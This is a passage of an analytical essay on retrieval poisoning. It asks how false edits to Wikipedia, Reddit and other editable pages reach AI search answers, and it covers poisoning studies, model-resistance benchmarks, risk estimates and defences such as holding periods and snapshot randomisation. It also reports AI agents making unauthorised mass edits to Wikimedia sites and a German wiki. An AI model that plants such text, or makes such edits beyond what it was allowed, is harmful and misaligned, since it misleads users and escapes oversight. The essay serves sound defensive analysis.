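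Nothing in these reports suggests that the agents put a false statement into an article, so the case is more useful as evidence about detection than about poisoning. According to *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), the Foundation started its investigation after reading reports of similar behaviour elsewhere. It also expressed concern about how much effort it took to find the activity and identify who was responsible.

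Sandboxes and tool settings are not patrollers' main focus, and the revert-risk models were trained only on article edits. Agents that edited articles would face more of the checks described above. The Foundation has said it worries that agents could make misleading edits "at scale", which would give volunteers more edits to check in the same amount of time.

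## What AI systems do with false text they retrieve

Suppose nobody catches the false sentence about the lighthouse closing in 1962, and someone asks a chatbot whether the lighthouse is still in use. The chatbot may still answer correctly. Its search may not return the Wikipedia article, or it may link to the article but say the lighthouse is working, because another page contradicts the false sentence. Or the chatbot may repeat the false claim, with or without a link.

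Three separate events matter here. Exposure means that the false text reaches the model, citation means that the answer links to the altered page, and repetition means that the answer makes the false claim. If an answer never makes the claim without exposure, then:

P(repetition) = P(exposure) × P(repetition given exposure)

If an AI system retrieves false text for 60% of questions and repeats it in half of those cases, it gives a false answer to 30% of the questions. Published success rates for poisoning range from 0% to 100%, partly because some researchers made it nearly certain that the system would receive the false text, while others left that to a search engine.

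### Planted passages in a copy of Wikipedia

In an early and widely cited test, *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) made it nearly certain that a language model would be given false text. They split a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. They chose three sets of 100 factual questions, picked a wrong answer to each question, and added five passages supporting that answer to the database. For each question, the system retrieved the five closest passages and gave them to PaLM 2, a Google language model. PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer to 91% to 100% of the questions, depending on the question set and the version of the attack.

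The size of the database made little difference because PaLM 2 received only five passages, and 95% to 100% of them were planted. It therefore rarely had a true passage to compare with the false ones. In another test, the system retrieved 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, and still gave the false answer 41% of the time. An agent that could search several times before answering gave the false answer for 52% to 72% of questions.

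The test also assumed that the attacker knew the question in advance and could add text directly to the database. It skipped the steps of editing a live article, getting past a patroller and waiting for a snapshot, so the 91% to 100% applies only if those steps succeed.

One comparison test is closer to an ordinary hoax. The researchers planted false passages without adapting them to the retrieval software, so in two of the three question sets the system retrieved far fewer of them. The wrong answer still appeared for 57%, 69% and 100% of questions in the three sets. A hoaxer who knows nothing about AI retrieval could therefore mislead a chatbot if the hoax happens to answer the user's question.

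Later attacks need less text. *ToxicRAG* (2026), for example, limits the attacker to one planted document per question. But the basic system in *PoisonedRAG* lacked a reranker, a model that many working systems use to pick the best few retrieved passages. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), Yang, Liang and colleagues tested two ordinary rerankers trained only on unpoisoned text, using 500 questions and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model.

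The *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded 72.6% of the time without a reranker and 32% to 35% of the time with one. A reranker also cut another attack's success rate from 85.8% to between 3% and 7%. The researchers then designed an attack to get past rerankers, and it succeeded 71% to 72% of the time. When they planted one document instead of five, it still worked for 58.6% of the same questions and 31.6% of questions in another set.

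A reranker estimates how well a passage answers the question, not whether the answer is true. It can rank clumsy text that merely resembles the question lower, but a clear, relevant and false sentence should rank as high as a true one. The exact percentages may not apply to large commercial systems. The models in the main tests had no more than 9 billion parameters, and even with a reranker and no planted text, this system answered only about 40% of the questions correctly.

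### One altered page, many questions

Someone who edits a public page usually can't fill a model's input with false passages and doesn't know how users will word their questions. Zhang and colleagues studied this more realistic case. They wrote 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling an internet service or finding brunch in Detroit. Most questions within a topic were rewordings of the same few requests. Three open deep-research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) answered them using Google search results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

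The attack depends on recurrence, which is the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves a given page:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page / all questions in the topic

A page with a recurrence of 1 comes up for every wording of the question. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same editable page for two or more questions. STORM had 163 such pages and Co-STORM had 54. They had 37 in common, and altering one of those could affect both agents.

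For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the editable page that came up most often. Whenever that page appeared in an agent's search results, their software added about 13 words recommending something invented, such as a restaurant or a dating app. This simulated an edit without changing the live page. The agents usually saw only the search engine's extract of about 25 words, so the planted text made up about a third of what they read from that page.

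| Share of reports | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the planted text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report repeated the recommendation | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report repeated it, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's summary gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. The detailed results show that this range counts only the cases where the agents were exposed to that text. Across all reports, the agents repeated the recommendation in 22% to 37%.

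Co-STORM is designed to add every search extract to its notes, so it cited the altered page every time it retrieved it. It repeated the planted recommendation in only half of those reports. When the researchers cut the planted text to about eight words in one topic, Co-STORM still cited the page every time but repeated the recommendation only 15% of the time. Counts of how often AI products link to Wikipedia or Reddit are therefore a poor measure of how often they repeat the claims on those pages.

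Agents that read a whole page instead of a short extract were not much safer. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of three complete Reddit threads per topic, which were typically about 1,000 words long. The planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of what the agents retrieved, but they repeated the planted recommendation in 30% to 53% of the reports where they had retrieved it, or 18% to 31% of all reports. This full-page test is closer to what happens when an agent opens a full Wikipedia article with one false passage.

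The attack was less effective on some topics. In the main test, the altered page never came up for questions about weight-loss supplements, because hardly any editable page recurred. For cryptocurrency, the agents repeated the planted text in 0% to 30% of the reports where they had seen it, whereas they recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of such reports. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models are less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency. The rate was also low for the vacuum cleaners, at 14% to 18%, perhaps because a question about two named products gives little reason to recommend a third. Most topics had only 11 questions, so one report could change a rate by about ten percentage points.

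The researchers also tested Co-STORM on 460 questions about supplements, adapted from real Reddit posts. They chose compounds with little good evidence behind them and planted a recommendation for an invented compound. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and mentioned the invented compound in 46 reports (10%).

These questions were much more varied than the rewordings in the main test, and the search returned the poisoned page only about a third as often. When it did return the page, the false text was repeated 46% of the time, compared with 51% in the main test. In these tests, how often the false text was repeated therefore depended mostly on how often the search returned the page. A 10% rate is still worrying for questions about what people put in their bodies.

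### What the study leaves out

The study provides more evidence about Reddit than about Wikipedia. Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of the editable pages that the agents retrieved. Wikipedia and four other sites together supplied 6% to 9%, so Wikipedia made up at most about 1.6% of all retrieved pages. The researchers chose topics on which people want advice from other users.

The researchers also didn't measure how long planted text would survive moderation. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a Reddit spokesperson says the company has been detecting and removing manipulated content for 20 years, but doesn't say how long that content stays up. Search engines take time to pick up new text, so a comment that moderators delete within minutes may never reach an agent.

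Zhang told 404 Media that language models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website "almost the same". The experiment doesn't show this, because the researchers planted text only on editable pages. To test the claim, they would have to put the same text on both kinds of page and compare how often the agents repeated it.

The researchers could only count the commercial agents' citations, because they couldn't intercept the searches. Only 3 of the 748 citations by OpenAI's agent (0.4%) were to editable sites, compared with 12.1% of Gemini's. Gemini also cited 102 editable pages for more than one question in the same topic, so one altered page could influence several of its reports. A single altered Reddit thread would probably affect few of OpenAI's reports, although an agent can use pages that it doesn't cite. These counts don't show how often either agent would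 repeat a planted claim.

### When sources disagree

No other page contradicted the planted recommendations, since nobody had written that the invented restaurant did not exist. But other pages may contradict a false date in an encyclopedia article by giving the right one, and the model then has to choose between the two dates.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested how models handle false text in search results. They used 15,476 articles about invented people, organisations and events, so that models could not answer from memory. Several articles supported the right answer to each of the 587 questions. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 65.1% without the false article to 18.2% with it, and the share for GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 27.2% to 3.8%.

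The models could have searched further but rarely did. GPT-5 searched or opened articles an average of 6.6 times per question with the false article present and 6.5 times without it. The models also stayed confident when they were wrong. People using the same search tool got 98% of questions right without the false article and 93% with it. The group was small and worked on only part of the material, but its results show that ordinary checking could usually find the right answer.

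The test is harsh for questions about famous subjects, because a model's training would help it reject a false page about them. It is more realistic for obscure subjects, such as a little-known lighthouse, about which a model may know almost nothing. All six models tested came from OpenAI, and none was newer than GPT-5.

A model that can't tell which source is right could at least tell the user that the sources disagree. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models read about 1,000 words of text containing two conflicting answers to a question and nearly always gave one without mentioning the other. The researchers had asked for only a name, which discouraged caveats, but the models still failed to mention most of the conflicts when the researchers dropped that instruction.

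Longer answers leave more room to mention a disagreement. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested three leading models by giving them contradictory web passages and asking for three-paragraph reports on 100 subjects. The models still often took one side, and instructions to be balanced helped only a little. Someone who asks about the lighthouse may therefore get a confident answer even if the model has read both that it closed in 1962 and that it is still in use.

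### Do stronger models resist better?

Stronger models usually resist false text better than weaker ones from the same developer, but differences between developers can be larger than that gap. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced the top one or top three real search results with fabricated pages that promoted a particular product or service. They ran six versions of the attack on each question, or 264 attacks per model, and counted how often each model recommended what the pages promoted.

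| Developer | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini: 0.8% | GPT-5.4-nano: 6.4% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: 9.1% | V4-Flash: 20.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 21.2% | Gemini 3 Flash: 31.4% |

The stronger model did better in each pair, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the weaker models from the other three developers. These models were recent when the study came out in mid-2026, but the strongest models of late 2026 are newer.

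Chen and colleagues assumed that attackers could publish new pages but could not change trusted sites such as Wikipedia. Their results therefore don't show how much a model would rely on a false sentence in a Wikipedia article. Researchers could test this without editing the live site by changing one fact in each of several hundred saved articles and keeping the other search results the same.

Stronger models, like Wikipedia's patrollers, are also much better at rejecting crude falsehoods than plausible ones. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models forged documents along with real ones and tested them on questions that required combining several sources. On two sets of questions, when the forgeries simply replaced one fact with another, Qwen-Turbo, a low-cost model, adopted the false answer 24% of the time, and the four stronger models did so 3% to 8%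 of the time. With more carefully written forgeries, the rates were 58% to 70% for Qwen-Turbo and 28% to 55% for the others. These figures come from the test condition that generally favoured the attacker.

Apparent agreement between sources also made false claims more persuasive. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted product in 39% of cases when one fabricated source supported it, 55% with two different sources and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made little difference. Circular citation creates the same appearance of agreement, because sources that seem separate are repeating one claim.

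The position of the fabricated pages in the search results had no clear effect. Shah and Ozgur suggest that models rely too much on whatever comes first, but they always put the false article first, so they couldn't separate the effect of its position from that of its content.

The models that best resisted the fabricated results seem to have done so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that these results looked coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. OpenAI's models searched very little, which suggests that they relied more on their training. This approach should help less with new or obscure subjects.

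A further test supports this explanation. The researchers asked the models about add-ons for AI agents, a recent kind of product, and supplied three fabricated pages recommending an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had resisted nearly all the earlier attacks, accepted the invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases. The stronger GPT-5.5 accepted it in 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But when the researchers asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent, and planted nothing in the search results, Claude wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases.

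## From Wikipedia's record to an estimate of risk

Multiplying the figures for survival, exposure and repetition gives a rough chance that one false edit on a public page ends up in one AI answer. The calculation depends on five premises:

1. False text will last about as long in future as it has in the past.
2. People who poison pages for AI systems behave like past vandals.
3. AI systems come across pages in much the same way as readers do.
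4. AI systems repeat the false text they retrieve.
5. Other editable sites deal with false text as Wikipedia does.

All five need some correction. The first holds up best and the fifth worst.

### The first four premises

Many of the figures for how long vandalism survives on Wikipedia are old. Cobb collected his in 2009, before ClueBot NG existed. Language models have since made it much easier to write convincing false text. But when Magnus repeated his experiment after fifteen years of changes to the site, he got much the same result.

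Newer evidence also suggests that human review can be slow. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (2026) follows the edits of about 33,000 newcomers. When other editors undid one of these edits within 48 hours, they took a median of 105 minutes. In Carlini and colleagues' data, the median for all reverts was about 5 minutes. Some of the difference must come from the kind of edit, since newcomers make many honest mistakes that take longer to judge than an obscenity.

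Some of the speed with which Wikipedia appears to correct bad edits may come from how researchers count. The newcomers themselves undid about one in nine of their quickly reverted edits, typically after a minute. A study that includes such cases makes Wikipedia's volunteers look faster than they are. It therefore seems safe to project forward the general pattern, in which crude damage is removed quickly and plausible falsehoods stay, but less safe to project the exact percentages.

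The typical vandal is a poor model for someone who wants to influence a chatbot. Most of the vandalism in Cobb's sample was adolescent fooling around, whereas people who write for AI systems often have something to sell. Moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum say that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy have been covertly posting there so that chatbots will pick up the text, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. 404 Media also reports that Wikipedia editors have noticed a lot of promotional text.

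A company like this has good reason to write carefully and to post again after a removal. Averages based mostly on juvenile vandalism will understate its chances of success, so hoaxes, paid editing and planted falsehoods are better comparisons.

Unlike Magnus, however, a seller has to name a product in the text, and an editor who recognises the advertising can delete it without checking any facts. Editors would probably remove a recommendation for an invented restaurant from a Wikipedia article sooner than an invented detail about David Hume's wrestling.

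AI systems differ from human readers in which pages they open and how old their copies are. For answers based on a web search, the main problem is age. Zhang and colleagues point out that search engines take time to pick up a change and may later rank old pages lower or drop them.

The right survival figure to use depends on when the search engine copies the page. If it copies the page an hour after a false edit and a user asks about the subject the next day, the one-hour figure applies, even if a volunteer removed the edit in between. If the search engine takes a day to return to the page, most false edits will already be gone. The estimate below covers only answers based on a search, not training, where a single false sentence may have no effect.

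**What models repeat.** The fourth premise is wrong if taken literally. The three open agents that Zhang and colleagues tested often left out the planted text they had retrieved, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every fabricated page in the main test by Chen, Ren and colleagues.

The calculation needs only the rate at which models repeat false claims they read, so it doesn't assume that they repeat all of them. That rate depends heavily on the subject as well as the model, as GPT-5.4-mini's acceptance of the invented add-on showed. The estimate therefore applies to systems that repeat false claims about as often as the three open agents did. For a system that repeats them half as often, every result would be half as large.

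### The estimate

The chance that one edit reaches one answer is the product of three factors:

P(false answer) = S(t) × P(exposure given the text is there) × P(repetition given exposure)

Here S(t) is the chance that the text is still on the page when the search engine copies it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where the text was always on the page, the product of the other two factors was between 22% and 37%. Multiplying that range by Wikipedia's survival rates gives the following results.

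| Type of edit | Still on the page | Chance of reaching one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical bad edit, after an hour | 32–36% | 7–13% |
| Typical bad edit, after a day | 10–20% | 2–7% |
| Planted fib, after an hour | 83% | 18–31% |
| Planted fib, after a day | 58% | 13–22% |
| Subtle edit that has survived | 100% | 22–37% |

These results combine figures from different sites and different kinds of text. The survival rates come from Wikipedia, where editors were removing vandalism, ordinary bad edits and invented claims about philosophers. The repetition rates come mostly from Reddit pages where researchers had added recommendations for things that don't exist. Nobody has followed a single false sentence from the edit to the answer. The ranges reflect only differences between studies and between agents, so they are not margins of error, and the true figure for a particular page could easily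 lie outside them.

The results are probably too high for a random page, because Zhang and colleagues altered the pages their agents retrieved most often. With the 10% rate from their more varied questions about supplements, the chance falls to 1–2% for a typical bad edit after a day and about 6% for a planted fib.

But someone who alters several pages can succeed more often. When the researchers altered the three most frequently retrieved pages for each topic instead of one, the agents repeated the recommendation in 33% to 46% of reports.

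Multiplying averages can also underestimate the risk, because well-written false text both lasts longer and misleads models more often. Suppose half of all false edits are crude, with a 5% chance of lasting a day and a 10% chance of misleading a model, and half are plausible, with chances of 60% and 50%. The averages are 32.5% and 30%, which multiply to just under 10%. But crude edits both last a day and mislead a model 0.5% of the time, and plausible ones do so 30% of the time, so the true average is about 15%. It is safer to estimate crude and plausible edits separately, as in the table.

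The chance that false text reaches any one answer is also a poor measure of the total damage, which depends on how long people keep asking while the text is live. Suppose users ask an AI system ten questions a day for which an altered page is relevant, the system always reads the current version, and it repeats the false text 22% to 37% of the time. The 21 of Cobb's cases that were corrected fastest were live for less than three days combined, so together they would produce about 6 to 10 false answers. The slowest case, which lasted 106 days, would produce between 230 and 390.

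A subtle falsehood that nobody recognises may still disappear when an editor rewrites the paragraph around it. *WPTokens* (2026) traces the text of French Wikipedia from August 2001 to April 2026. Excluding reverts and the edits they undid, it finds that 60.6% of all the sentences editors had added were still there at the end. The rest had gone, but an editor who rewords a sentence may keep the false claim in it. Ordinary rewriting seems too slow to be much protection, because many of the sentences had had years in which to disappear.

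### Other editable sites

The fifth premise matters because so much of the text that AI systems retrieve comes from outside Wikipedia. How long bad edits survive on Wikipedia depends on features that other sites may lack, above all a public history that lets almost anyone find and undo them.

| Site | Public history | Can outsiders undo a change? | Who checks new text | Who may remove text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
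| English Wikipedia | Nearly every version | Yes, on most pages | Bots, many patrollers, people with watchlists | Almost any editor |
| Small-language Wikipedias | Nearly every version | Yes, on most pages | Often few local volunteers, with some help from other wikis | Almost any editor, if administrators allow it |
| Dormant wikis | Often every version | Often | Perhaps nobody | Any editor who still visits |
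| Reddit | No earlier wordings | No | Each community's moderators, automatic filters, voters | The author, moderators and Reddit |
| YouTube | No earlier wordings | No | Automatic systems, company staff, channel owners | The uploader and YouTube, plus the author of a comment |

Small-language Wikipedias use the same software as the English one, so they differ mainly in their editors. Their few active volunteers can't watch every article around the clock. A small group can also gain control of a site, as the nationalist administrators of Croatian Wikipedia did.

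The share of edits that volunteers revert does not measure how well they watch a site. If they revert 4 edits in 100, they may have caught all 4 of the bad ones or only 4 out of 20. The reverted share was 5.3% of 153.6 million revisions on French Wikipedia. On the Wikidata database, it was 19% for English and 3.7% for Swedish, according to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*.

Revert rates also depend on who edits. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that Wikipedias with a larger share of logged-out edits tended to have higher revert rates (a rank correlation of 0.62). A low rate in Swedish is therefore not evidence that false text lasts longer there. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of Swedish page histories, as Cobb did in English. The histories are public, and the work would take one fluent reader perhaps a few days.

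A dormant wiki can have a complete edit history and a working undo button and still be almost defenceless against false text, because both depend on someone checking the edits. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a little-watched German wiki in 2026 before this became public. Wikipedia's survival figures for false text are likely to be far too low for such a site. The site's pages may rarely come up in searches, but one of them could be the only source on an obscure subject.

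Reddit has more than 100,000 active communities, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024). Moderators can remove a comment but, unlike Wikipedia editors, can't correct its wording. Users can vote a comment up or down, which changes how prominently it appears. A program called AutoModerator applies rules automatically, somewhat like Wikipedia's edit filters.

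The best evidence on how well the voting works comes from Corsi, Seger and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2024), in *Crowdsourcing the Mitigation of disinformation and misinformation*. According to *How Good Are Communities At Moderating Misinformation*, a summary of their study, they narrowed about 9 million Reddit comments related to climate change down to 23,300 associated with websites rated as unreliable. They then compared the votes on these comments with the votes on more credible ones.

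Users generally voted the unreliable material down. Voters in the science and technology forums were strict, while those in a forum called TooAfraidToAsk were more inclined to vote it up. The effect was strongest from 2016 to 2019 and weakened after 2020. The overlap between what users voted down and what moderators removed also shrank over time.

This is good evidence that Reddit has no single survival rate, and that a forum's norms matter more than the site's software. It is weaker evidence about planted recommendations, because a friendly sentence about a restaurant is harder for voters to recognise than a link to a notorious website. Votes also mostly hide comments rather than delete them, so an AI system that fetches the whole thread may still read them. When Zhang and colleagues put their text at the end of full Reddit threads, which they considered the worst position for an attacker,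 the agents still often repeated it.

Nobody seems to have measured how long planted comments last on Reddit, so there is no sound way to estimate S(t) there. The 22–37% in the last row of the table is a reasonable figure for a comment that stays up on a page these agents often retrieve. Reducing it by Wikipedia's survival rates would assume that Reddit's moderators work as fast as Wikipedia's patrollers, and there is no evidence for or against that.

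YouTube is even less like Wikipedia. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested read only the text around a video, such as its title, description and comments. The uploader controls the title and description, and viewers can complain about them but can't edit them. YouTube pages made up 15% of what one agent, STORM, retrieved for product comparisons and 8.5% for questions about antivirus software. Someone who wants to influence those answers can upload a video and write its description.

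### Publishing a new page instead

The same is true of the whole web, which raises a serious objection to using Wikipedia's record at all. An attacker can publish a new page on a website where no patroller will revert it, and S(t) then stays close to 1 for as long as the owner pays for the site.

In 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article about an invented hot-dog-eating championship, and ChatGPT and Google repeated its claims within a day. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes a second article, about invented traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for the officers during the recording, Google's AI Overview described two of them as real.

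The test shows that a new page can be enough. But Germain chose a subject that nobody else had written about. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in the topic, which made it easy to dominate.

This advantage can disappear quickly. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had by then written about his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but it fits the view that a new page has less influence once other pages cover the subject. Germain expects AI systems to be reliable on questions such as what Plato's main ideas were, where very many sources agree.

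The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how often the agent would see the false text. An existing page that ranks well may be retrieved for most questions on its subject, but an edit to it may not last, whereas a new page lasts but may never be retrieved. In the main tests by Zhang and colleagues, the agents retrieved the altered page for 57% to 76% of questions. If a typical bad edit to such a page has a 10% to 20% chance of lasting a day, the agent would see it for about 6% to 15% of questions. A new page would do better if the agent retrieved it for more than about 15% of questions. To match a planted fib with a 58% chance of lasting a day, the new page would have to be retrieved for about 33% to 44% of questions. These comparisons assume that the model is equally likely to rely on either page, which nobody has tested.

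A new page easily passes those thresholds for an invented championship, but probably not for a country's best-known lighthouse, where editing Wikipedia would be the more effective method. Commercial questions may be more like the championship than the lighthouse. Germain cites a study he doesn't name, which found that when people asked for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first in about 44% of cases.

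Politics is another area where new pages may matter more than edits. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) examines the sources that four AI search products cited over seven days when answering questions about a Japanese election. The press supplied 46% to 61% of the citations and independent institutions 1.4% to 3.0%. The paper concludes that these products often rely on sources that candidates and parties can publish or change fairly cheaply. A party that wants a flattering answer can write on its own website, where Wikipedia editors can't revert the text.

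Researchers studying this wider problem have to measure something other than survival time. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) grades each cited source by its "content-injection barrier", much as Mochizuki and colleagues did. This measure can cover a new blog as well as a wiki, but it describes only how hard it is to get text onto a site. Two sites with equally low barriers can carry very different risks if volunteers remove false text from one within minutes and nobody checks the other.

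## Defences and what they cost

A company can defend an AI system at each step between a false edit and a wrong answer. The cheapest defences work well against text that Wikipedia's volunteers soon remove. A plausible false sentence that stays on the page for months gets past most of these defences, and the ones that might catch it cost more or also discard text written in good faith.

### Waiting before using an edit

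A holding period is a delay between an edit and its use by an AI system, which gives volunteers time to remove bad edits.

When the hold ends, the system has to check whether the new sentence is still on the page, and drop it if an editor has removed it. Using an older version of the page without this check only delays the error. In the lighthouse example, the false closure was on the page from 10:00 to 16:00 on Monday, so a system that always used the page as it stood 24 hours earlier would give the false answer from 10:00 to 16:00 on Tuesday.

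Of the 25 cases of vandalism that Cobb examined, editors had corrected 20 within a day, 21 within a week and 22 within a month. The table compares these with the hoax articles that Kumar and colleagues studied, timed from patrol to flagging. It also gives the number of edits to English Wikipedia that would be waiting at any moment, assuming 4.5 million edits a month.

| Holding period | Cobb's cases kept out | Hoax articles kept out | Reduction in total time that Cobb's corrected cases spend in the copy | Edits waiting |
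|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 80% | 92% | 3% | 150,000 |
| One week | 84% | 94% | 14% | 1 million |
| 30 days | 88% | 96% | 36% | 4.5 million |

A one-day hold is enough to keep out most vandalism. If 500 of every 10,000 edits are vandalism, a one-day hold keeps out 400 of them and delays the 9,500 good edits by a day. Extending the hold from a week to a month keeps out another 20 and delays the good edits by a further 23 days.

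The fourth column is much less encouraging than the second. The 106-day case, which dominates the total, still enters the copy after a one-day hold and stays there for 105 days, so a short hold barely changes what a system finds if it reads the copy at a random moment. Holding works well against a brief edit that somebody has timed well or that a search engine happens to pick up, but poorly against errors that go uncorrected for a long time.

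A hold is also weaker against careful writing. A one-day hold would have kept out about 42% of the fibs that Magnus planted. A month-long hold would have kept out the rewritten text about Amish Shah, which lasted 17 days, but not most of the Woodard articles.

Holding edits back makes some answers out of date. If the lighthouse really closes on Monday, a system with a one-day hold will be wrong until Tuesday, and one with a 30-day hold will be wrong for a month. A hold on all edits would also delay corrections, keeping old falsehoods in the copy for longer. A company could hold only additions and let removals through at once, but then a vandal's deletion of a true sentence would take effect immediately.

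A company can delay fewer edits by holding only suspicious ones. At the ORES threshold described earlier, the model leaves 74.3% of edits unflagged but still flags 90.8% of the damaging ones. If a company held only the flagged edits for a day, about 39,000 would be waiting instead of 150,000. This would still keep out about 73% of the bad edits (0.908 × 0.80), assuming a bad edit's score is unrelated to how long the edit lasts. In practice, the unflagged edits would probably include many of the plausible bad edits, but a one-day hold would not have stopped most of those.

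Some Wikipedias use FlaggedRevs, a software extension that can keep edits by less trusted users from general view until a volunteer reviewer accepts them. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, urged English Wikipedia to adopt it in January 2009, after vandals had falsely reported the deaths of two US senators. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022), which draws on 17 language editions, concludes that such systems "may have a substantial upside with relatively little downside". Many people consider FlaggedRevs a success, particularly on German Wikipedia, but only a tiny proportion of language editions use it, and its code appears poorly maintained.

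On a site with this kind of review, an AI company could take the last accepted version of each page instead of the newest one. This would cost the company almost nothing, because volunteers would do the reviewing. But the protection depends on what reviewers look for, and one who checks only for obvious vandalism would accept the 1962 closure.

### Safer snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to protect snapshots from frontrunning, or well-timed edits. In the first, the export program copies the articles in random order over a longer period, such as 24 hours. Nobody can tell when it will reach a particular page, so false text is certain to be copied only if it stays up for the whole period.

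Random ordering would protect an estimated 89.5% of articles. This estimate is based on the ratio of the average time to detect vandalism (2.5 hours) to the length of the export (24 hours).

That calculation treats every falsehood as if it lasted about 2.5 hours, but most last minutes and a few last months. For a falsehood that appears as the export begins and stays up for time L, the chance of capture is:

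P(captured) = min(L, 24 hours) / 24 hours

The overall risk is the average over all cases. In Cobb's data, the 20 cases that lasted less than a day total 1,501 minutes. The other five count as a full day each, which adds 7,200 minutes. The average for all 25 is 348 minutes, or 24% of a day, so random ordering would protect about 76% of articles. The five slow cases account for 20 of the 24 percentage points of risk, because random ordering doesn't protect against text that stays up longer than the export takes.

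Twenty-five cases are too few for a firm estimate. The true share of vandalism that lasts more than a day could be from about 7% to 41%, which would put the protection between roughly 56% and 88%. The revert times that Carlini and colleagues collected also suggest that 89.5% is too high. About 10% of reverts took more than a day and another 22% took between an hour and a day, so the protection could be at most about 89%, even if every revert in these groups came as early as possible. For falsehoods like Magnus's, the protection would be between 16% and 41%.

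The 24% risk of capture isn't directly comparable with the 6.5% success rate that Carlini and colleagues estimated for frontrunning without any defence. The 6.5% is a cautious estimate, and someone who knew the exact copying time would do far better. Random ordering is worth having because it removes that advantage and takes very little effort. Carlini and colleagues add that it would work less well if someone used several accounts to put the text back after each revert. It may also not suit the Foundation's newer export system, which doesn't depend on copying pages one at a time.

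Their second proposal is to copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime before releasing the files. They calculate that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Only trusted editors' changes would count, because otherwise a vandal could use the waiting period to delete true sentences from the snapshot.

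Holding back a release suits snapshots better than live answers, because a monthly file loses little if it comes out a day or even a week late. Carlini and colleagues warn that both defences would be weaker for quiet articles and for languages with few moderators, and that neither would stop changes that look valid to a human reviewer.

Developers could compare two monthly snapshots without waiting for Wikimedia to act, and train only on sentences that appear in both. This would remove almost any malicious edit that editors corrected within the month, however well the attacker had timed it. It would also remove new facts and any sentence that an honest editor had reworded, unless the software could match the two wordings as the same claim. That loss seems acceptable for most articles, since the next month's comparison would include the new text.

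### Judging text by its history

A fixed wait is the same for a stranger's first edit as for the work of someone who has written reliably for ten years. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) proposed using each author's record instead. Authors gain reputation when later editors keep their work and lose reputation when later editors quickly undo it. The size of the change depends on the later editor's own reputation, so a vandal with a new account can do little damage to an experienced editor's reputation.

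WikiTrust, a browser plug-in from the same university, extended the idea from authors to text. It scored each passage by the reputation of its author and of later editors of the page, and highlighted doubtful passages in yellow or orange. A new account's sentence about the 1962 closure would start highlighted, and the colour would fade as established editors changed the page and left the sentence alone. The project's server was offline by September 2017.

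Adler and de Alfaro tested the author scores on the histories of the French and Italian Wikipedias. They called an edit short-lived if the next few revisions undid at least 80% of it. On French Wikipedia, 5.7% of all edits by logged-in authors were short-lived, compared with 23.9% of edits by those with low reputations. But low-reputation authors made only 32% of the short-lived edits.

The system caught far more short-lived edits when the researchers included people without accounts, whom it always treats as newcomers. Low-reputation authors then accounted for 83% of the short-lived edits, but about half of their edits were not short-lived. A company that held back everything from low-reputation authors would delay about as many lasting edits as short-lived ones.

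Honest newcomers bear most of that burden. Adler and de Alfaro explain that the system can't trust a new account more than a known bad one, because a vandal with a poor score could then gain trust by registering again.

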